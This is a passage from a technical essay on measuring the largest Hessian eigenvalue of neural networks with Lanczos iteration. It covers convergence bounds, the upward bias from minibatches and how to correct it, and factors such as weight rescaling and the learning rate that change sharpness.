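Lanczos iteration gives better estimates than power iteration because it keeps the earlier vectors that power iteration discards. Power iteration's second estimate is the curvature along Hb = (10, 4, 1), where the unwanted second entry is still 40% of the first. Lanczos iteration can also use b = (1, 1, 1), and the best combination is Hb − 1.91b, or about (8.09, 2.09, −0.91), where the second entry is only 26% of the first. The third Lanczos estimate is exact because three perpendicular vectors span the whole three-dimensional space. In a real network, the run stops long before the vectors span the whole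 space, so its accuracy depends on how quickly the top Ritz value converges.

### How fast the estimate converges

In 1992, Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved a bound that holds for every matrix with only positive eigenvalues, provided the start vector is equally likely to point in any direction. As Urschel states it, for n weights and m steps,

average of (λmax − estimate)/λmax ≤ 0.103 × [ln(n(m − 1)⁴)/(m − 1)]².

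The average is over start vectors. For 25 million weights, the bound is 85% after 10 steps, 6.8% after 40 and 1.6% after 90. The bound depends on the number of weights only through a logarithm, so for 7 billion weights it is only 9.4% after 40 steps. Kuczyński and Woźniakowski also showed that the probability, over start vectors, that the relative error exceeds ε is at most 1.648√n · exp(−√ε(2m − 1)). For 25 million weights and 40 steps, the error is therefore below 3% with 99% probability. If some eigenvalues are negative, the bound on the average error still holds for the error as a fraction of the range from the lowest eigenvalue to the highest.

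These bounds cover the worst possible matrix. An older type of bound depends on how far the top eigenvalue stands clear of the rest, through the ratio

γ = (λ₁ − λ₂)/(λ₂ − λₙ),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues and λₙ is the smallest. For the ResNet-50 that Vigna and Bontemps fine-tuned, γ is about 0.43 if the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, and each further Lanczos step divides the bound on the error by about 12. Each step of power iteration divides its error by only about 2. If the second eigenvalue were just 1% below the first, the factors would be about 1.5 and 1.02.

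The older bound also starts with a factor of about n, because so little of a random start vector lies along the top eigenvector. The bound takes about 9 steps to fall below 100% if it shrinks by a factor of 12 per step, and about 47 steps if it shrinks by a factor of 1.5.

In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) report step counts that fit this account. They tracked λmax while training many networks, using 40 Lanczos steps for image classifiers and 45 for translation and language models. The estimate converged for every network except a ResNet with an unusual order of components, whose top eigenvalue lay very close to the bulk. They used 200 steps for that network.

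Closely spaced eigenvalues reduce the accuracy of the estimated eigenvector more than that of the estimated eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 99, the curvature along any mixture of their eigenvectors is between 99 and 100, so the eigenvalue estimate is within 1% even if the vector points halfway between the two. O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft (1979), in *Estimating the Largest Eigenvalue of a Positive Definite Matrix*, showed that power iteration often gives a good eigenvalue after very few steps even when its vector converges slowly. Del Corso (1995), in *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start*, proved that any bound on the vector's error must depend on the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues. Ranking networks by λmax requires only the eigenvalue, but testing whether a shift in the data moves the minimum along the top eigenvector also requires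 the vector, so it is harder to do reliably.

### Rounding errors and memory

On a real computer, the vectors do not stay perpendicular, because each product carries a small rounding error. Part of that error lies along the top eigenvector. Once a Ritz value has converged, further multiplications amplify this part until the iteration produces the same eigenvalue again. These duplicates are artifacts, since in exact arithmetic a run from a single start vector returns each distinct eigenvalue at most once. They barely change the estimate of λmax, but they would inflate a count of outliers, so that a ten-class network with nine outliers might appear to have twelve.

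The usual remedy, called reorthogonalization, is to subtract from each new vector its projections onto all the earlier ones, instead of only the last two. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, do this twice per step, which keeps the vectors perpendicular to within the machine's rounding error. Their implementation is fewer than 20 lines of Python. Gilmer and colleagues also reorthogonalize at every step and store the vectors as 64-bit numbers. The extra arithmetic is negligible compared with the Hessian-vector products, at least for runs of this length.

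The program needs extra memory because it has to keep every vector. At 64-bit precision, one vector for 25 million weights takes 200 megabytes, so 40 steps need 8 gigabytes and 200 steps need 40 gigabytes. Madras and colleagues used 3,000 eigenvectors for a network trained on photographs of faces, and they say their main constraint was space rather than time. For 25 million weights, 3,000 vectors would take 600 gigabytes.

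Madras and colleagues say that m steps give good estimates of the top m eigenvectors, which is too optimistic. In the worked example, two steps gave Ritz values of 9.52 and 1.91, but the second-largest eigenvalue is 4. Ritz values at the ends of the spectrum converge first, so a researcher who wants the ten largest eigenvalues needs well over ten steps.

### Negative eigenvalues

Lanczos iteration approaches both ends of the spectrum at once, so the largest Ritz value estimates λmax. Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, whatever its sign. For H = diag(10, 4, −12), it would converge to −12. Finding a negative eigenvalue instead of λmax is a risk early in training, since Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues dominate the spectrum of an untrained network but disappear within the first 1% of training steps. A researcher who prefers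 power iteration can add a constant c to every eigenvalue by using Hv + cv in place of Hv, then subtract c from the result.

Lanczos usually takes longer to resolve the negative end of the spectrum because the ratio γ is smaller there. If the lowest eigenvalues are −1 and −0.9 and the highest is 800, the gap at the bottom is about 1/8,000 of the remaining range. Alain and colleagues found that computing the 20 largest eigenvalues took much less computation than computing the three most negative ones.

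Alain and colleagues also compared the true loss of a small digit classifier with the parabola that each eigenvalue implies. Along the most negative direction, the parabola was a poor approximation once the step exceeded about 0.05 times the gradient's component in that direction. Along the top eigenvector, it was still acceptable for steps about as large as the gradient's component. So the top eigenvalue describes the loss over steps of finite size, at least in the one architecture they examined closely.

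Some measures of sharpness require positive eigenvalues. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose one that depends on how unevenly curvature is spread over the directions within a layer. Their formula takes powers of the eigenvalues, so they replace the negative ones with their absolute values, reasoning that these are usually very small. In the ImageNet network that Ghorbani and colleagues examined, the negative eigenvalues nearly canceled the positive ones, and taking absolute values would raise the total from 0.015 to 0.883. That network's Hessian covered all the layers together, so the effect might be smaller within a single layer, but this would be worth checking before discarding the signs.

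### Checking a run

The simplest check is to plot the largest Ritz value against the number of steps and stop when it levels off, which is how Gilmer and colleagues judged convergence. Another check uses the residual, which is the length of Hy − θy for a Ritz value θ and its matching unit vector y. At least one true eigenvalue lies within that distance of θ. The residual takes almost no extra computation, because it equals βₘ times the last entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector of T. After two steps of the worked example, the residual is 1.72, so some eigenvalue lies between 7.8 and 11.2.

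Neither check proves that the eigenvalue is the largest one. If the worked example had started from (0, 1, 1)/√2, which is perpendicular to the top eigenvector, two steps would have returned exactly 4 and 1 with a residual of zero, and the run would have ended without finding the eigenvalue at 10. A random start is almost never exactly perpendicular to the top eigenvector, but it can be close enough that the estimate levels off at a lower eigenvalue before rising again. Parlett, Simon and Stringer (1982) discuss this problem, which they call misconvergence, in *On estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm*.

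van Dorsselaer, Hochstenbach and van der Vorst (1999), in *Computing Probabilistic Bounds for Extreme Eigenvalues of Symmetric Matrices*, supply the missing upper limit. Each new Lanczos vector is a polynomial in H applied to the start vector, qₘ₊₁ = pₘ(H)q₁, and the run itself determines the polynomial. Let c be the size of the start vector's component along the top eigenvector. The component of qₘ₊₁ along the same eigenvector is then c · pₘ(λmax) in size, and it cannot exceed 1 because qₘ₊₁ has length 1. So pₘ(λmax) is at most 1/c. Nobody knows c, but for a random start it is easy to calculate a value that c exceeds with, say, 95% probability.

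In three dimensions that value is 0.05, so pₘ(λmax) is at most 20 with 95% probability. If the start vector in the worked example had been drawn at random, this bound would place λmax between 9.52 and 19.2 after two steps. With more steps, the polynomial rises more steeply above the largest Ritz value, so the upper limit falls. Computing this limit takes far less time than another Hessian-vector product. A simpler check is to repeat the run from several random start vectors on the same data, since a chance misconvergence is unlikely to happen every time.

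### Estimating the whole spectrum

The same steps also approximate the full set of eigenvalues. Each Ritz value gets a weight, the square of the first entry of its unit eigenvector of T, and the weights add up to 1. In the worked example, T has weights of 0.41 at 9.52 and 0.59 at 1.91, while the true spectrum has a third of its eigenvalues at each of 10, 4 and 1. The two match exactly in their average (5), average square (39) and average cube (355). In general, m steps reproduce the averages of all powers of the eigenvalues up to 2m − 1, as weighted by the start vector.

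That weighting is the squared length of the start vector along each eigenvector. It was equal for all three eigenvectors in the example, but it varies for a random start. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature therefore repeats the run from several random vectors and averages the results, replacing each Ritz value with a narrow bell curve to get a smooth density. Estimating the trace takes even less computation. For a random start, α₁ is on average the trace divided by the number of network weights, so one Hessian-vector product gives an unbiased estimate, and more start vectors reduce its variance.

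Ghorbani and colleagues tested the method on a network small enough to compute the exact eigenvalue density, with 15,910 weights and 1,000 handwritten digits as training data. For a single start vector, 80 steps reproduced the smoothed density to within 10⁻¹⁴, and they chose 90 steps for their larger networks. When they averaged over ten start vectors, the area between the estimated and exact densities was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each density. Another method, based on fixed polynomials, missed almost all the detail with the same number of Hessian-vector products.

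The figure of 10⁻¹⁴ describes the smoothed curve for one start vector in one tiny network. It is not the error of λmax in a ResNet-50, where no exact value is available for comparison. A single outlier among 25 million eigenvalues also makes up only 0.000004% of the density, so a close match between two densities is weak evidence about the largest eigenvalue. The Ritz value and its residual are better evidence.

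Ghorbani and colleagues ran 90 Lanczos steps on CIFAR-10 in about an hour with ten Tesla P100 processors. On the full ImageNet training set, 90 steps took about 20 hours for a ResNet-18 and about three days for Inception V3, an image classifier with 27 million weights. Newer processors are much faster, but testing the between-network claim may require such a run for each of a hundred networks.

### Software and its limits

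Few researchers now need to implement Lanczos iteration themselves. Alain and colleagues passed a function that returns Hv to the eigenvalue routine in SciPy, a general scientific library for Python. That routine saves memory by periodically compressing its stored vectors into a smaller set and restarting. Zhang and colleagues computed the spectrum of each layer with PyHessian, a library built for neural networks. *Position* (2025) argues for separating the code that multiplies a matrix by vectors from the code that finds its eigenvalues. It introduces curvlinops, a PyTorch library that presents the Hessian and several cheaper approximations as objects that a program can multiply by vectors, so the same eigenvalue routine works on any of them.

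The most serious limit concerns networks too large for one processor. PyTorch's standard tool for training them, Fully Sharded Data Parallel, splits the weights across devices in a way that prevents the second differentiation. According to *Why HVP, not full H*, a documentation page for another PyTorch library, the workaround is to return to differences between gradients, computed at θ + εv and θ − εv. Taking a step to either side cancels the largest part of the approximation error, but the rounding problem that Pearlmutter described remains, and the user has to choose ε with care. (The page puts the full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights at about 200 petabytes. At four bytes per entry it would be about 200 exabytes, a thousand times more.)

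Batch normalization causes problems even in small networks. In the PyTorch benchmark from ICLR Blogposts, it slowed the forward calculation and used up the memory, so the benchmark used a ResNet-34 without it. Batch normalization also makes the Hessian depend on how the training set is divided into batches, because it relies on batch statistics.

Every product in Lanczos iteration must use the same matrix. If a program draws new examples for each product, each step multiplies by a different Hessian, and the eigenvalues of T no longer approximate those of any single Hessian. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore removed every source of randomness from their calculation, including data order, random changes to the images, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also summed the products from different batches in 64-bit precision.

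## How far does a minibatch distort the estimate?

If every Hessian-vector product uses the same minibatch, Lanczos iteration works on a single matrix, the Hessian of the minibatch loss rather than of the training loss. This difference makes the estimate of λmax too high on average. Stopping Lanczos too early makes the estimate too low, but that is the only one of the two errors that more steps remove.

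To isolate the sampling error, Vigna and Bontemps enlarged the sample while keeping the Lanczos start vector and the number of steps (ten) fixed. The top eigenvalue was 897.5 with 64 images, 639.9 with 128, 462.6 with 256 and 522.0 with 512. If the eigenvalues are spaced like those of their ResNet-50, ten steps leave a Lanczos error of only a few percent for a typical start vector, so nearly all of this variation comes from the choice of images. The estimate rose between 256 and 512 images, which can happen because the upward bias holds only on average.

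### Why the error is upward

Let v be the top eigenvector of the full Hessian H, scaled to length 1, and let H_B be the Hessian on a minibatch B. Since λmax(H_B) is the largest curvature in any direction, it is at least the curvature along v:

λmax(H_B) ≥ vᵀH_Bv.

Now average both sides over all minibatches. If every example has the same chance of selection, the average of H_B is H, so

average of λmax(H_B) ≥ vᵀHv = λmax(H).

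The top eigenvalue λmax is a convex function of the matrix because it is a maximum of linear functions. By Jensen's inequality, the λmax of a minibatch Hessian is therefore, on average, at least as large as the λmax of the full-data Hessian. The Hessian on a batch of 2b examples is the average of the Hessians on two batches of b, so by the same argument, doubling the batch size never raises the average estimate.

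The two sides are equal only if v is a top eigenvector of every minibatch Hessian. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) states the same inequality but says that equality requires identical matrices, which is too strict. The matrices diag(4, 0) and diag(2, 0) differ, yet their top eigenvalues average 3, which is also the top eigenvalue of their average.

Suppose a training set has two examples, with Hessians diag(4, 0) and diag(0, 4). The full Hessian is their average, diag(2, 2), so its top eigenvalue is 2, but a minibatch containing either example alone gives 4. Averaging over ten thousand such minibatches would still give 4, with a standard error of zero. Andreyev and Beneventano describe a small linear network that behaves this way. Its two inputs are perpendicular, and each uses its own pair of weights, a and b, whose product must be 1 or −1 to fit the label.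 When the labels are fit, each example's Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue, a² + b², which equals 4 when the weights are about 1.93 and 0.52.

Minibatch bias can change how networks rank by top eigenvalue when its size differs between them. If a second network's Hessian is diag(3, 0) on both examples, its top eigenvalue is 3 on minibatches and on the full data. The first network then has the larger top eigenvalue on minibatches (4 against 3) but the smaller one on the full data (2 against 3).

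The trace has no such bias, because the trace of an average is the average of the traces. In the two-example case, the trace is 4 for each minibatch and for the full data.

### Curvature on a second minibatch

Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, measured a closely related effect in ALL-CNN-C, a convolutional network with about 1.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-100. They found the top 100 eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton matrix for one minibatch of 512 images, then computed the curvature along each eigenvector on every minibatch in the training set. The average over all the minibatches gives the full-data curvature. The minibatch that supplied the eigenvectors overstated the full-data curvature about tenfold, while the other minibatches gave values close to it.

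To see why, let u be the top eigenvector of one minibatch, and let a second minibatch have the Hessian H̃, with eigenvalues λ̃ₚ and eigenvectors ũₚ. The curvature of the second minibatch along u is

uᵀH̃u = Σ λ̃ₚ(uᵀũₚ)².

The squared overlaps add up to 1, so the curvature along u is a weighted average of the second minibatch's eigenvalues. It equals the largest eigenvalue only if u is also a top eigenvector of H̃. If the top eigenvalue is 100, the others are near zero and the squared overlap with the top eigenvector is 0.1, the curvature along u is about 10. Tatzel and colleagues found that different minibatches had very similar eigenvalues but poorly aligned eigenvectors, so misalignment accounts for most of the gap. They call this gap regression to the mean, because a direction selected for its extreme curvature on one minibatch usually has less extreme curvature on the next.

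The tenfold figure compares λmax(H_B) with uᵀHu, the full-data curvature along the minibatch's top eigenvector u. The full Hessian may have higher curvature in another direction, so the minibatch overstates the full-data λmax by at most tenfold and could overstate it by much less.

The gap also appeared with the true Hessian in place of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and it was smaller with 2,048 images. In ALL-CNN-C the relative error grew by more than three orders of magnitude over training. Across nine networks trained on CIFAR-10, it tended to rise with the number of weights. Both trends are a problem for the between-network claim because, at a fixed minibatch size, a larger or longer-trained network may appear to have higher curvature than another with the same full-data curvature. They also cast some doubt on trends observed within a single training run. An appendix to *Neumann Optimizer*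 (2017) calls minibatch eigenvalues "very noisy" but reports that the largest one clearly rises, almost linearly, during training, and some of that rise could come from growing minibatch bias.

The correction that Tatzel and colleagues propose is to take the directions from one minibatch and measure the curvature along them on another. For λmax alone, this requires just one more Hessian-vector product, to compute uᵀH̃u. Because the second minibatch played no part in choosing u, the result is an unbiased estimate of uᵀHu. It is not an unbiased estimate of λmax, because uᵀHu cannot exceed λmax(H). The two readings therefore bracket the correct value:

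average of uᵀH̃u ≤ λmax(H) ≤ average of λmax(H_B).

In the two-example case, an independently drawn second minibatch gives 4 or 0 with equal probability, which averages to the correct value of 2.

Tatzel and colleagues tested the correction by using curvature to estimate the uncertainty in a network's weights. On CIFAR-10, the corrected version behaved much like one computed from all 40,000 training images, while the single-minibatch version was erratic when it relied mainly on the curvature. This is good evidence that the corrected curvatures are realistic, though the experiment did not test λmax specifically.

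### One minibatch or a new one at each step

Lanczos converges to λmax(H_B) if it uses the same minibatch at every step. This estimate is reproducible but biased upward. Drawing a new minibatch at each step does not necessarily remove the bias, as the two-example case shows.

If the run starts from q₁ = (1, 1)/√2, the first product with the full Hessian, diag(2, 2), is 2q₁. This gives α₁ = 2 and β₁ = 0, and the run ends with the correct top eigenvalue, 2. With minibatches of one example, the first draw might be diag(4, 0). The product is then (4, 0)/√2 and α₁ is still 2, but subtracting 2q₁ leaves (2, −2)/√2, so β₁ = 2. The second step gives α₂ = 2 whichever example comes next. Both rows of the matrix T are then (2, 2), so its top eigenvalue is 4 instead of 2.

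Both α values are correct for the full Hessian, and the error is entirely in β. In general, each αₖ is an unbiased estimate of the full-data curvature along qₖ, because qₖ depends only on earlier minibatches. But βₖ is the length of a remainder that includes the sampling noise, and noise makes a vector longer on average. These larger off-diagonal entries tend to raise the top eigenvalue of T. The residual is no longer a valid check either, because its formula requires every product to use the same matrix.

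*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) analyzes a similar problem, in which each Hessian-vector product has an independent error that averages zero. Those errors come from finite differences between gradients and are much smaller than the errors of small minibatches, so the analysis does not show that Lanczos tolerates minibatch noise. According to *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026), the error of a minibatch product falls with the square root of the batch size, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples and a hundred times the computation.

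When power iteration instead uses a fresh minibatch at each step, each step measures the new minibatch's curvature along a vector that earlier minibatches determined, as in the two-minibatch correction. The measured curvature is therefore at or below λmax(H) on average.

### How the bias depends on batch size

Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, derived a formula for the bias by treating the minibatch Hessian as the full Hessian plus a random matrix. Let P be the number of weights, N the number of training examples, b the batch size and σ² the typical variance of a Hessian entry from one example to the next. Define the noise level s by

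s² = Pσ²(1/b − 1/N).

When P, b and N are all large, the minibatch estimate is

- λmax + s²/λmax, if λmax is greater than s;
- 2s, otherwise.

If s is 50 for minibatches of 128 examples, it is about 16 for minibatches of 1,280, provided the training set is much larger than either batch.

| Full-data λmax | Estimate from 128 examples | Estimate from 1,280 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 32.5 |
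| 40 | 100 | 46.3 |
| 60 | 101.7 | 64.2 |
| 100 | 125 | 102.5 |

The bias is largest for the flattest networks. With 128 examples, networks with top eigenvalues of 20 and 40 are indistinguishable because the estimate reflects only the noise. A study that ranked such networks on small minibatches might find no correlation with OOD error even if the full-data eigenvalues predicted it well. If σ differs between networks, the study might instead rank them by how much their Hessians vary from example to example.

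The derivation assumes that the full Hessian has few nonzero eigenvalues, which fits the observed spectra, and that the entries of the random matrix are only weakly dependent, which is harder to justify. Granziol and colleagues tested the formula on a 15.3-million-weight version of the image classifier VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-100. At several points in training, they averaged the top eigenvalues of ten minibatches of 128 images, and the predictions fell within one standard deviation of the results. This is a fairly weak test, because the standard deviation was large and they estimated the finite-batch correction at about 30% for this batch size. A related formula for the Gauss-Newton matrix fit better. The variance of the Hessian rose sharply late in training, and the gap between minibatch and full-data eigenvalues widened with it, which agrees with the trend in ALL-CNN-C.

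They also suggest estimating the full-data value by working backward from a minibatch. If the estimate is λ′, solving the formula gives

λmax = ½(λ′ + √(λ′² − 4s²)).

For λ′ = 125 and s = 50, this gives 100. It cannot recover the top eigenvalue when λ′ is close to 2s, because every top eigenvalue below s produces the same estimate.

Andreyev and Beneventano measured the gap directly by changing the batch size while keeping a trained network fixed. For a network with two hidden layers, trained on about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gap was roughly proportional to 1/b. The same held before training and for a convolutional network. This matches the formula for networks with λmax above s. When the batches approached the size of the dataset, the gap was around 1 for eigenvalues near 500. (The batch size used in training also changes the full-data λmax, which is a separate effect.)

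If the gap is proportional to 1/b, doubling the batch size halves it, so twice the average estimate at 2b minus the average at b should give the full-data value. For the first network in the table's last row, estimates of 125 at b and 112.5 at 2b would give 100. Each average must come from many minibatches. With Vigna and Bontemps's single samples, the rule gives 285 from the pair at 128 and 256 images but 581 from the pair at 256 and 512.

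No single batch size is adequate for every network, so each network needs its own check that the estimate stays stable as the batch grows. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, used the same 500 training examples for every Lanczos step and found that about 500 were enough for a stable estimate. Such stability suggests that no large bias remains, because a large bias would keep shrinking as the subset grew.

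### Settings that change the number

Even on the full training set, λmax depends on which version of the loss the program differentiates.

Batch normalization uses batch statistics in training mode, but in evaluation mode it uses fixed averages saved during training. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) found a different curvature profile after switching a network to evaluation mode. In that mode, the largest eigenvalues of two versions trained with different weight penalties differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018) also attributes the large eigenvalues of its ResNet-32 to evaluation mode.

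*Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026) uses training mode, with the same batches for every product, to reflect the loss that training minimized. For predicting OOD error, evaluation mode makes more sense because the network predicts in that mode. Evaluation mode also makes each image's loss independent of the rest of the batch, which the proof of upward bias requires.

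Dropout should be off, and Tatzel and colleagues removed it entirely to isolate the effect of sampling. Using the same random pattern of dropped units for the whole run would give Lanczos a fixed matrix but leave the bias. The loss under dropout is an average over many patterns, so by the same convexity argument, a single pattern overstates the top eigenvalue of the averaged loss's Hessian on average.

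The argument also applies to augmentation, the random flips, crops and color changes that many programs make to training images. One pass through an augmented training set samples only some of the possible images. Granziol and colleagues note that with heavy augmentation the reference becomes the whole distribution of augmented images, so the 1/N in their formula disappears and some bias remains even when b equals N. Using the original images avoids this remaining bias.

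Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to a slightly smaller value, such as 0.95. For cross-entropy at fixed weights, this changes only the part of the Hessian outside the Gauss-Newton matrix, which does not depend on the labels. Training with smoothed labels has a larger effect because it produces less confident networks. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference in scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability on the correct class. This is about 0.001 at p = 0.999 and 0.048 at p = 0.95. Measuring every network on unsmoothed labels gives them the same loss, although a network trained with smoothing will not be at a minimum of it.

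Weight decay adds β to every eigenvalue. Tatzel and colleagues used β = 0.0005, which is negligible next to a top eigenvalue in the hundreds but adds 12,500 to the trace of a network with 25 million weights. A program that includes the term should therefore subtract it before comparing networks.

### A procedure for comparing two networks

If the training set is small enough, the best solution is to use all of it, which leaves only the Lanczos error. Otherwise, the two-minibatch bracket gives a conservative comparison of networks A and B:

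1. Use the same loss for both networks: original images, unsmoothed labels, no weight decay, dropout off and batch normalization in evaluation mode.
2. Draw 20 non-overlapping subsets of equal size at random from the training set and arrange them in ten pairs. Use the same pairs for both networks.
3. On the first subset of each pair, run Lanczos for each network until the residual is below 1% of the top Ritz value, and repeat a few runs from new start vectors. The Ritz value is the high reading.
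4. On the second subset, compute the curvature along the eigenvector from step 3. This is the low reading.
5. To test whether A is steeper, subtract B's high reading from A's low reading in each pair. Average the ten differences and divide their standard deviation by √10 to get the standard error. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.26 standard errors.
6. If the interval is entirely above zero, A has the higher λmax. If not, repeat step 5 with the networks exchanged. If neither test succeeds, use larger subsets.

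For example, an average difference of 15 with a standard deviation of 12 has a standard error of 3.8 and an interval from about 6 to 24. The true difference in λmax is probably at least 6, and it may exceed 24 because the sampling bias shrinks the measured difference. The interval accounts only for variation in the choice of images for these two networks. Comparing two training methods also requires several networks trained with each, since λmax can vary between training runs.

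With 2,500 images per subset and 40 Lanczos steps, the ten runs process about a million images per network. A run on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images processes two million, so the subsets save little there. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, a full-data run processes about 51 million, roughly 50 times as many as the ten subset runs.

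## What sets the top eigenvalue besides the quality of the solution?

Even when λmax is measured exactly, a difference between two networks may reflect how they represent their functions or how they were trained, rather than how well they will handle new data. The scale of the weights, the confidence of the predictions and the learning rate can all change λmax substantially without a matching change in OOD error. These factors are mainly a problem for the between-network claim, because in comparisons of datasets or single inputs for one trained network, only confidence varies of the three.

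### Rescaled weights

A simple example is a network with two weights that multiplies its input by u and then by v. If the only training example has input 1 and label 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Every pair with uv = 1 is a minimum, where the Hessian has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²) and eigenvalues u² + v² and 0. The top eigenvalue is therefore 2 at u = v = 1 and 100.01 at u = 10, v = 0.1. Both networks compute the same function, so they make the same error on every input, including out-of-distribution inputs.

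Networks of rectifiers allow the same change, because multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number multiplies its output by that number. If the first layer's weights grow by a factor α and the next layer's shrink by α, the function stays the same. The Hessian entries within the first layer shrink by α², and those within the next layer grow by α². Unless the Hessian is zero, a suitable α can therefore make the top eigenvalue arbitrarily large. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* uses this rescaling to construct arbitrarily sharp minima. Rescaling can also inflate the trace, which equals u² + v² in the two-weight example, just as the top eigenvalue does. An older definition of flatness is the size of the region where the loss stays low. The same paper proves that this region has infinite volume around every nontrivial minimum, so this definition can't distinguish between them.

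*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that each hidden unit can have its own scale, so a layer of 1,000 units allows 1,000 independent rescalings. Swapping hidden units also preserves the function, but it only reorders the weights, so the eigenvalues don't change.

Layers can differ in scale even if nobody rescales them after training, because training can preserve an imbalance in the starting weights. In the two-weight example, the gradient is ((uv − 1)v, (uv − 1)u), so when the steps are very small, u² and v² change at the same rate and their difference d stays constant. At the end of training, λmax is √(d² + 4), which is 2.00 for a start at (0.1, 0), 4.47 for (2, 0) and 100.02 for (10, 0). Networks that start at different scales can therefore differ in λmax for this reason alone. This is less of a problem among networks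 trained with the same recipe.

Batch normalization adds another free scale because it cancels any change in the overall size of the weights just before it. Doubling those weights leaves the function unchanged but cuts the curvature with respect to them to a quarter. *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019) folds the normalization parameters and saved averages into the weights before computing the Hessian, to make λmax comparable between runs. This removes the free scale within a layer, but in a ReLU network, one layer's weights can still be scaled up and the next layer's scaled down without changing the function.

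The most widely used reply is adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define the worst-case version as

S(θ) = average over batches B of max [L_B(θ + Δ) − L_B(θ)], over all Δ with ‖Δ/|θ|‖ ≤ ρ.

The division is entry by entry, so a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. If ‖·‖ is ordinary length and ρ is small, the rise in loss at a minimum is

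½ρ²λmax(DHD),

where D is the diagonal matrix of the absolute weights and H is the Hessian on the batch. In the two-weight example, DHD has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) at every minimum, so its top eigenvalue is always 2.

Lanczos iteration can find this eigenvalue with little extra code. The program multiplies the vector by |θ| entry by entry, computes the Hessian-vector product, and multiplies the result by |θ| again. The upward bias from small batches remains because the formula averages a maximum over batches. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead search for the worst Δ with about 20 gradient steps. Their main experiments limit the largest relative change in any single weight rather than the length of the whole vector, so those results do not translate directly into λmax.

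### Confidence

Rescaling changes the curvature while preserving a network's outputs exactly. Making a classifier more confident also changes the curvature, but it changes the classifier's probabilities without changing its predicted classes.

A two-class classifier with a single weight w and score wx is trained on one example at x = 1 and one from the other class at x = −1. Its Hessian is again p(1 − p), where p is the probability it assigns to the correct class. The last column gives the loss if a shift changes the label at x = 1 to the other class.

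| w | p | λmax | Loss after the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 10.0 |

All three classifiers predict the same class for every input, so they have the same error under any shift. The flattest one has the highest loss on the inputs they misclassify, so flatness could look harmful in a study that measured OOD loss instead of OOD error.

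*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that when deep networks were trained with cross-entropy, λmax typically rose for most of training and then fell. For two classes, the paper writes the Gauss-Newton matrix as an average over examples of p(1 − p) times the outer product of the score's gradient with itself. The outer product tends to grow throughout training, but p(1 − p) falls sharply near the end, because once the network classifies most examples correctly, training can lower the loss further just by increasing the final layer's weights. Two networks that stopped at different training losses may therefore differ in λmax mainly because one is more confident.

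Adaptive sharpness does not solve this problem. In the one-weight example, the rescaled Hessian is w²p(1 − p), which falls from 0.42 at w = 2 to 0.005 at w = 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also report results with logit normalization, which divides the class scores (logits) for each input by their standard deviation:

f̃ₖ = fₖ / √[(1/K) Σⱼ(fⱼ − f̄)²],

where K is the number of classes and f̄ is the average score. The scores (4, 1, 1) and (8, 2, 2) both become (2.83, 0.71, 0.71), so enlarging the final layer no longer has any effect.

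However, besides changing the overall scale, the correction erases differences in confidence between inputs, and some of those differences may reflect how well the network has learned each input. With ten classes, no normalized probability can exceed about 0.76, so the normalized loss never gets close to zero. The trained weights may not be at a minimum of this new loss, and away from a minimum the gradient also contributes to the rise in loss, so the rise no longer corresponds to λmax.

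### The learning rate

Gradient descent with step size η subtracts η times the gradient from the weights. On a parabola with curvature a, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1 and every step overshoots by more than the last. For example, with a curvature of 20, gradient descent converges at η = 0.09, where the factor is −0.8, and diverges at η = 0.11, where the factor is −1.2.

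Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset at every step. In most of their experiments, λmax rose to the limit of 2/η and then hovered at or just above it, while the loss kept falling unevenly. For a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, the limit was 200. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, and λmax immediately began to rise, stopping only at the new limit of 300. When they made the steps small enough that the limit never applied, λmax in a VGG network rose from about 6 to 2,228.

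The limit also depends on momentum, which carries over a fraction μ of the previous step. It is (2 + 2μ)/η for Polyak momentum and (2 + 2μ)/((1 + 2μ)η) for Nesterov momentum. For μ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the limits are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues tested several values of μ and saw λmax level off at the predicted limits.

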